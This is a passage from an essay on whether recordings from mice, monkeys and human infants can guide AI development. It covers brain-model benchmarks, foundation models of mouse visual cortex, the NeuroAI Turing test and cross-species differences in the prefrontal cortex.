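where X is the amount of training data or computation, E is the level at which the score stops rising, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the remaining distance to E, and the next tenfold increase would halve it again.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the match between AI models and biology is now getting worse. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, the best match to monkey IT cortex improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The match declined among more accurate models.

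Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of published networks on newer recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of the same picture. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data matched the neurons better, but size, design and training data did not explain which of the more accurate networks matched best.

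One proposed explanation is that accurate networks use clues that people and monkeys do not. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object. The network that best matched the resulting maps captured about half of the variation in them. More accurate networks matched the maps much less closely, and sometimes relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks.

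Gokce and colleagues found that the match levelled off, rather than declined, as accuracy rose, so the decline may depend on which networks and recordings researchers choose. They also found that the score rises steadily with the number of pictures used to fit the map. For the THINGS macaque recordings, the score levels off only above 0.9, so low scores partly reflect a shortage of fitting data.

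Another reply is that models have little room left to improve on some of the tests. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) found that a network predicted neurons in a classic set of monkey IT recordings nearly as well as one monkey's neurons predicted another's. They argue that researchers should move on to harder tests, such as predicting what will happen next in a moving scene.

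Linsley and colleagues also showed that the decline is reversible. When they trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked in ClickMe, the networks matched monkey IT cortex significantly better. So one of the better ways to make a network more like a monkey's brain used mouse clicks from human volunteers instead of neural recordings, which are far more expensive to collect.

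Networks kept getting better at recognising objects without becoming more like a monkey's visual system, whether the similarity is falling or flat. Developers therefore can't use similarity to monkey neurons to judge which of two accurate vision models is better. Measuring that similarity could still help them spot a model that relies on watermarks to recognise objects.

### Foundation models of the mouse visual cortex

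Researchers also train networks simply to imitate the brain. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025; corrected April 2026) presents a foundation model of the mouse visual cortex. A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many purposes.

Researchers trained a model on neural recordings from mice watching action films. One large part, shared by all the mice, turns a film into a set of features. A small part for each neuron then combines those features, using its own weights, to predict the neuron's activity. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the shared part and fit only the small parts, which takes much less data. The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*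 (Weiler), a Stanford podcast page, calls the model a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex.

Several successors appeared in 2026, including OmniMouse, which draws on far more neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the organisations that released or began building foundation models of mouse or human brains that year. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

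Foundation models of mouse vision could make it easier to train AI on brain data. Li and Safarani each had to build a small predictive model before their recordings were of much use. With a good foundation model, a developer could estimate how a mouse's neurons would respond to millions of pictures without new recordings. Any gain would still depend on mouse vision containing something that a large classifier lacks, and results so far suggest that it contains little that such a classifier doesn't already have.

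### Prediction, explanation and the body

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, who led the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body. They planned to continue in person four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting.

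The size of neural foundation models raises doubts about whether they can provide explanations. An essay in The Transmitter, *Why neural foundation models work*, points out that a person can use Newton's laws to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A model with millions of parameters may never yield such a compact explanation. Another essay there, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, gives the Hodgkin–Huxley model as an example of a good theory because it describes a neuron's spike with only four variables. People can run a theory of that size in their heads, which makes them feel they understand it. The essay asks whether such understanding matters if AI can use a model that nobody understands to find drugs that work.

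People on the other side can reply that a model is much easier to study than an animal, because researchers can show it any film, silence any unit and repeat the experiment exactly. That helps only if researchers actually study the model. Two researchers, one of them the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, predict in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) that the training methods behind language models will transform neuroscience, but the article adds that scientists first need to understand better how the models work inside. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* is an early attempt to do this, applying methods for studying populations of real neurons to the units of the 2025 mouse model.

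A model of the brain that nobody understands can still supply training data for AI, but engineers have to understand a brain mechanism to copy it. Li and colleagues said the most important question was why mouse data had helped, since the answer might let them build the useful principle into a network and stop recording mice.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues for including the body because using its "mechanical intelligence" can simplify what the nervous system has to control. A leg's springiness, for example, can absorb a stumble before the brain reacts. The article accepts that researchers can study some parts of the brain separately, particularly where all the signals pass through one type of cell, as they do when they leave the retina. Eventually, though, researchers have to join the parts together.

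The evidence favours giving models of movement a simulated body. For example, the virtual rodent's controller had activity resembling that of real rats' motor areas. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that networks first trained on the basic skill of reaching, in a closed loop with a simulated body, had activity closer to that of the cortex. The case is weaker for vision. Models without a body predict activity in the visual cortex quite well, but that may be because most of the mice had their heads clamped and the monkeys had to keep their eyes still during the recordings.

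### The NeuroAI Turing test

The embodied Turing test measures only behaviour. Feather and colleagues think this is not enough for a model of the brain, and in 2025 they proposed the NeuroAI Turing test. A model passes only if its behaviour and internal activity both match an animal's as closely as another animal's do.

They argue against judging by behaviour alone because different processes can produce the same output. A model of the whole animal must pass a test of behaviour, since any difference in behaviour means that something inside differs, but passing doesn't show that it works like the animal. For example, the winning agent in the Mouse vs. AI competition found its target almost every time but predicted mouse neurons poorly, although noise in the recordings may have lowered its score.

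Some researchers expect powerful networks to arrive at the same internal description of the world regardless of their design. If so, testing behaviour might be enough. Feather and colleagues counter that the best description depends on physical limits, which differ between brains and computers. They leave open which of the brain's limits matter.

For the internal part of the test, researchers choose a measure of distance between two sets of responses, such as one based on the linear map. They calculate the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two groups of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger.

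A model can be judged by whether it predicts one monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do. This standard is usually lower than the noise ceiling, the score a perfect model of that particular monkey could reach, because individuals differ. If one monkey's neurons predicted another's with a corrected score of 0.8, a model that also reached 0.8 would pass, and researchers would stop treating the remaining 0.2 as a failure of the model. If the animals predicted each other badly, passing would mean much less, and researchers would have to find out whether the animals really differ or the recordings are poor.

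The test is too easy to pass with few animals, because a model passes when researchers fail to find a difference, and small samples usually leave them unable to find one. Two monkeys provide at most two distances between brains, one in each direction, and two between the model and a brain. Even if both model distances were larger than both distances between brains, that order would arise by chance at least one time in six, so the result could never meet the usual standard of one in twenty. The THINGS recordings and those of Safarani and colleagues each come from two monkeys. The rule against systematically larger distances gives some protection, but researchers would need more animals to make a pass convincing.

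Feather and colleagues present the test as a guide for AI development as well as neuroscience, though they accept that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence. As a guide for AI, it has the same drawback as the embodied version, because a network that outperforms people, as EVA-02 does at recognising objects, would fail it.

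## How far mice and monkeys can stand in for humans

Most of the recordings available to engineers choosing an animal as a guide come from mice. A mouse is a good substitute for a person on some questions, such as how hunger changes what an animal learns, but a poor one on others, where a macaque is only partly better.

### Eyesight, hands and memory

Researchers measure how sharp an animal's eyesight is by finding the finest stripes it can tell from plain grey. They count the stripes in cycles per degree of the visual field, where a cycle is one dark stripe and one light one. Mice can see up to about 0.5 cycles per degree, pigmented rats about 1, and people with 20/20 vision 30. Macaques see at least as well as those people. From a metre away, the narrowest stripes a mouse can make out are 17 millimetres wide, compared with 0.3 millimetres for a person. People and macaques also have a fovea,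 a small patch of the retina where vision is sharpest, and they constantly move their eyes to point it at whatever interests them. Mice have no fovea, which makes them a poor model for studying how people decide where to look.

Running makes neurons in a mouse's visual cortex more active. According to The Transmitter, movement has the opposite effect, or none, in marmosets and macaques. Foundation models of the mouse visual cortex are trained on data from running mice, so any training data they supply for machine vision may reflect a trait peculiar to mice.

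Rats and macaques also look for food differently. According to *Foraging with the frontal cortex*, macaques search large areas by sight for energy-rich food, while rats search nearby by smell. The article compares macaques to Airbus and rats to a local grocery store. Both firms need accounting, so someone could study accounting in the shop and apply the lessons to Airbus, but the shop may have no research department to study. Hunger and the dopamine error signal are like accounting in that rodents and monkeys seem to handle them in much the same way.

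Rats and mice can reach for a pellet and turn a seed in their paws, but adult rodents lack the nerve fibres that, in macaques and people, run directly from the motor cortex to the neurons controlling the hand muscles. Macaques are therefore a better model than rodents for a robot that has to pick up a coin, though film of human hands is easier to get.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds, is a harder case. In the standard test, a monkey sees where a target is, waits, and then points or looks to where it was. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, impairs both monkeys and people on such tasks, according to *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models*. In monkeys, neurons in this region keep firing for the remembered place throughout the wait.

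Several laboratories have looked in rats for the neurons that, in monkeys, keep firing while the animal holds something in memory. Laubach, Amarante and colleagues (2018), in *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?*, report that none found them in substantial numbers. When rat neurons did keep firing, the activity accompanied something the rat was doing, such as holding down a lever or keeping still. Rats with damage to the supposed equivalent of the monkeys' prefrontal area could still solve a radial arm maze. Rats clearly have working memory, but they may not store it as monkeys do.

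Macaques also have a far richer social life than laboratory mice. They track rank and alliances and link an individual's face to its voice. Neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond to categories such as another monkey's age, sex and emotional state, according to *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), an account of a US National Science Foundation meeting. Macaques and marmosets can reproduce the core traits of autism better than mice can, according to The Transmitter's *Monkeys* page.

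### Whether rodents have a prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex is the brain region most associated with planning, following rules and changing strategy. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Wang (2026) proposes building a large model of the brain with this region at its core, and expects it to inspire more general AI. Wang illustrates the region's role with a card-sorting test in which people match cards by shape or colour. The rule changes without warning, and they must work out the new one from their mistakes. Whether a mouse can help with such a project depends on whether it has a prefrontal cortex.

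In humans and monkeys, most of the prefrontal cortex (PFC) is granular, which means the fourth of its six layers contains many small, densely packed granule cells. A rodent's frontal cortex has no such layer. Izquierdo (2024), in *A Cross-Species Analysis of Prefrontal Cortex Homology*, writes that by this criterion alone rodents "undisputedly lack a PFC".

In 1948, Jerzy Rose and Clinton Woolsey had offered a broader definition, which identified the prefrontal cortex by its input from the mediodorsal nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. In rats, this nucleus sends fibres to the inner wall of the frontal lobe, so rats seemed to have a prefrontal cortex after all. Better methods of tracing nerve fibres later showed that the nucleus also sends fibres to the anterior cingulate and premotor areas of monkeys, and to a rat area that helps to control movement, so the connection doesn't single out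 one region.

The strongest objection to treating the rat's inner frontal wall as the counterpart of the monkey's dorsolateral cortex is that the rat would then have nothing to correspond to the monkey's own inner wall. Monkeys and people have areas on that wall, numbered 24, 32 and 25, that lack a granular layer. These match the rat's inner-wall areas in position, layers and connections, and Izquierdo reports that in rats and macaques they send fibres to corresponding parts of the striatum. The anatomist Todd Preuss concluded in 1995 that rodents "probably do not provide useful models of human dorsolateral frontal lobe function".

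In *The Two Prefrontal Streams*, Vertes, Palomero-Gallagher and Halassa (2024) divide the rat's prelimbic area, the rodent's area 32, in two. They accept that its back and lower part resembles area 32 in primates. But its front and upper part exchanges fibres with the outer segment of the mediodorsal nucleus, as the dorsolateral cortex of monkeys does. They also cite an experiment in which a cue told mice whether to attend to a light or a sound, and the mice had to remember the instruction until both appeared. Researchers switched off several frontal areas, and only the prelimbic area mattered specifically during the wait. Its neurons fired in a sequence that depended on the instruction.

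Their other evidence is that the tree shrew, a close relative of primates, has a granular layer in the area that occupies the same position. Vertes and colleagues therefore propose that several primate areas evolved from one like the rodent's, much as the separate areas for touch and movement in other mammals evolved from one like the opossum's single area. This is plausible, and the mouse experiment is good evidence that the area holds rules. But if one ancestral area gave rise to several, experiments on mice can't show what each of them does or how they work together, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

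*Primate homologs of mouse cortico-striatal circuits* used brain scans to compare connections between the cortex and the striatum in mice, macaques and humans. No mouse circuit matched 85% of the points in the human striatum or 69% of those in the macaque striatum. Only 31% of the human points matched no macaque circuit. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the researchers compared connections only with regions that have an agreed counterpart in every species. A point connected mainly to the dorsolateral cortex was therefore unlikely to match any mouse circuit.

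The large excitatory neurons in the third layer of the cortex also differ between the two species. In mice, those in the frontal cortex are nearly the same as those in the visual cortex, while in rhesus monkeys they differ greatly in structure and in the signals they receive, according to *Pyramidal Neurons Are Not Generalizable Building Blocks of Cortical Networks*. An artificial network built from identical units is therefore closer to the mouse's design than to the monkey's. Inhibitory neurons also make up a larger share of cortical neurons in primates (25% to 34%) than in rodents (15% to 20%), according to *Developmental dynamics of marmoset prefrontal cortical SST and PV interneuron networks*.

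A macaque's frontal lobe still differs from a human's in more than size. The same article counts 35 prefrontal areas in macaques and 45 in people. *A revised perspective on the evolution of the lateral frontal cortex* (2023) reports that the frontal cortex of Old World monkeys, the group that includes macaques, follows the same plan as that of apes and humans except in the folds at the very front. Brain scans in *Differential functional organization of amygdala-medial prefrontal cortex networks in macaque and human* showed that links between the inner frontal wall and the amygdala, which is important for emotion, are also arranged differently in macaques and humans.

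Laubach and colleagues surveyed researchers who study the rodent frontal cortex and found little agreement about what to call its areas or which to include. They suggest using the primate names for the cingulate areas, which would at least stop people from applying a result about one area to a different one. On the evidence, a mouse's frontal cortex is a reasonable guide to how brains monitor their own performance and adjust when rewards change, but a weak guide to the human dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

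### Size or design

Paul Werbos, who described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Wack, a radiology researcher at the University at Buffalo, think such differences reflect separate designs. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) ranks the brains of rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as four levels, each with its own way of carrying feedback signals around the brain and supplying the energy they need. They say they are ranking architectures, not thinking ability.

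In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) compared how white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, scales in rodents and primates. Its volume grows roughly as the number of cortical neurons raised to the power of 2.01 in rodents but only 1.08 in primates. A rodent cortex with ten times as many neurons would need about 100 times as much wiring, against 12 times for a primate. Primates save space by connecting a smaller share of their neurons over long distances. This is good evidence that a mouse brain enlarged to human size would not be a human brain.

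How human brains differ from monkey brains is less clear. Werbos and Wack rely on a study of ten mammals in which larger neurons had more ion channels in their membranes, so that the total capacity for electrical current stayed the same in each cubic millimetre of cortex. Humans were the only exception, with fewer channels than this rule predicts, and Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved supports more long-range wiring. But the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so much of the difference may be due to scale.

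The proposal is weakest on behaviour. Werbos and Wack write, without citing evidence, that rodents learn only from their own experience, whereas primates can learn by watching others. Yet Bennett Galef showed in the 1980s that rats come to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's breath. Gogola and colleagues report that even bumblebees can learn behaviours from one another that are too difficult for them to invent alone.

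Their comparisons with AI are also loose. They write that most current AI copies the rodent architecture, but they also compare models that activate only some of their parts for each input, a common design, to the primate strategy. Their advice that AI should progress by modelling other agents may be sound, but it doesn't depend on the ranking. For now, the four levels are two researchers' hypothesis, better supported by anatomy than by behaviour.

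### The case for monkeys and the case for rodents

In The Transmitter, Miller, Movshon and Tsao base much of their case for studying monkeys on differences in brain organisation. Compared with rodents, primates have much larger parietal and frontal lobes, visual circuits specialised for information about other members of their species, and a more modular brain. The three neuroscientists argue that primates therefore see the world differently and solve problems with strategies that rodents don't have. In their view, learning how a monkey copes with its physical and social surroundings could help engineers build robots that think and act like people.

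They also claim that animals, especially primates, are far more adaptive and efficient than any AI. The claim about efficiency is fair, and a monkey leaping between branches does things no robot can. The claim about adaptability no longer holds in general, given what AI agents now do in software and mathematics. AI researchers can learn most from monkeys about seeing, handling objects and living in groups.

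The main arguments for using rodents are the mouse's low cost, its availability in large numbers and the genetic tools developed for it. According to *Monkey in the middle*, rodents' brains also vary less between individuals than monkeys' do, which makes it easier to place an injury precisely and interpret the result.

Mice are also more capable than their reputation suggests. In a sound-sorting task that Jaramillo and Zador gave to mice and rats, the mice learned more slowly on average, but some learned as quickly as the average rat, and the mice were slightly more accurate late in training. The rule changed without warning, as in the card-sorting test, but the animals already knew both rules and only one sound changed its meaning, so the task is a weak test of reasoning with new rules.

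Rodents' technical advantage over monkeys is shrinking. Izquierdo describes how experimenters now use light or specially designed drugs to control chosen neurons in monkeys, although they have used light mostly to study sensation and movement. According to The Transmitter's *Nonhuman primates* page, injections before birth can make these tools, and gene editing, usable across a monkey's brain. Rodents will still be cheaper and available in larger numbers. AI researchers have good reason to pay for monkeys if they are interested in rules, hand use or faces, but little reason if they are interested in reward, hunger or navigation.

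### Language, teaching and culture

In "Darwin's mistake" (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli rejected Darwin's view that the mental difference between humans and other animals is one of degree and not of kind. They accepted that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another, but argued that only humans reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy. In their view, this one difference lies behind culture, our understanding of other minds, and language, which no laboratory animal has.

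In one matching test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. Baboons had passed a version with 16 icons in each display, but they may only have noticed how varied the icons were. Measured as entropy, the variety of 16 different icons is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and that of 16 identical icons is zero. With two icons the difference is only 1 bit, and the baboons did worse as the number of icons fell. This result fits the idea that they sensed variety better than it fits the idea that they understood "same".

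Several researchers defended continuity between human and animal minds in replies the journal printed. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that much of the human advantage comes from learning words for relations, and noted that chimpanzees taught symbols for "same" and "different" do better on such tests. Later experiments also narrowed the gap. Six of 29 baboons eventually learned the version with pairs, and in 2015 hooded crows passed it after learning only to match items by features such as colour and shape. The difference now looks more like one of degree, though a very large one, since most of the baboons never learned a task that young children pick up easily.

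Werbos and Wack mention a human case that fits Gentner and Christie's view, though one person's history can't settle the matter. Ildefonso, a deaf man, learned his first language in his late twenties. He could already plan and feel emotion, but he could reason abstractly about relations only once he had language.

Apes and children differ most in how well they learn from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both solved 68% of the problems about space, quantity and cause. Of the problems that required learning from a demonstration or reading someone's intentions, the children solved 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. A child who copies well can learn what earlier generations worked out and add to it. Some animals teach in a limited way, as when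 adult meerkats bring their pups disabled scorpions to practise on, but there is little evidence of teaching in mice, rats or macaques.

This gap is more serious for psychology than for AI, because AI developers can get language and culture from text. In 2023 Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 equalled or beat people on most of the analogy problems they tried. Penn and colleagues had considered this ability the most distinctively human, and GPT-3's developers needed no animal research to produce it.

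### A few species in artificial tasks

Psychologists have long worried about relying on too few species. In 1950 the psychologist Frank Beach counted the animals studied in decades of articles in his field's main journal, and found that the Norway rat had displaced nearly every other species. Most of the work had also narrowed to conditioning and learning. Seventy-five years later, Gogola and colleagues argue that the range of animals has shrunk because funders prefer research that promises to help patients and modern tools exist for only a handful of species. The mice used are also often nearly identical. For example, all the mice that Jaramillo and Zador compared with rats were young males of one inbred strain.

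Studying more species would help AI researchers find general principles. A mechanism found in both mice and rats may be an accident inherited from a common ancestor, but one that evolved separately in distant lineages is more likely to be a good solution to the problem. Birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago, and birds never evolved a layered cortex like ours, yet crows and monkeys show similar patterns of activity while they hold something in working memory. The crow is therefore the most useful comparison for this purpose among the animals in the workshop report.

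Squirrels, which Sutton chose to make a point about learning, may also be a better model of primate vision and action than rats. Mice and rats, the usual laboratory rodents, are active mainly at night and live near the ground, so they rely much less on sight than primates do. Grey squirrels are active by day and live in trees. *Frontoparietal connectivity as a product of convergent evolution in rodents and primates* describes scans in which the links between the frontal and parietal cortex of squirrels resembled those of marmosets, while those of rats did not. However, squirrels lack the genetic tools available for mice, and few laboratories know how to keep them.

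Artificial tasks may also make an animal seem less capable than it is. An octopus that fails a test designed for land animals may not be stupid, and Gogola and colleagues suggest that experimenters are not yet giving it the right tests. The same caution applies to mice, which learn a wheel-turning task thousands of times more slowly than they learn a maze.

### Human infants

Some researchers would rather start from babies than from any animal. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it than to write one that simulates an adult's. Infants have human brains, so there is no question of whether their prefrontal cortex corresponds to ours. Within a couple of years they also acquire abilities that laboratory animals lack, including words, pointing and learning by imitation.

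Infants are also easy to film. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of six months and just over two years, and on the words spoken around him. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. This is direct evidence that ordinary childhood experience contains enough information to link words to objects. Recordings of mice could not provide this evidence, because mice do not learn words.

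But researchers can't put electrodes in a healthy baby's brain, switch off its neurons or raise it in a controlled environment. They have to rely on behaviour, sensors on the scalp and the occasional scan, which show far less of the mechanism than a probe in a mouse's brain. The network also learned from video of what the boy had chosen to look at, what to pick up and whom to follow, and the video doesn't show how his brain made those choices. Researchers still need animals to study that, and the closest one that laboratories keep is the monkey, which moves its eyes and hands much as a child does.
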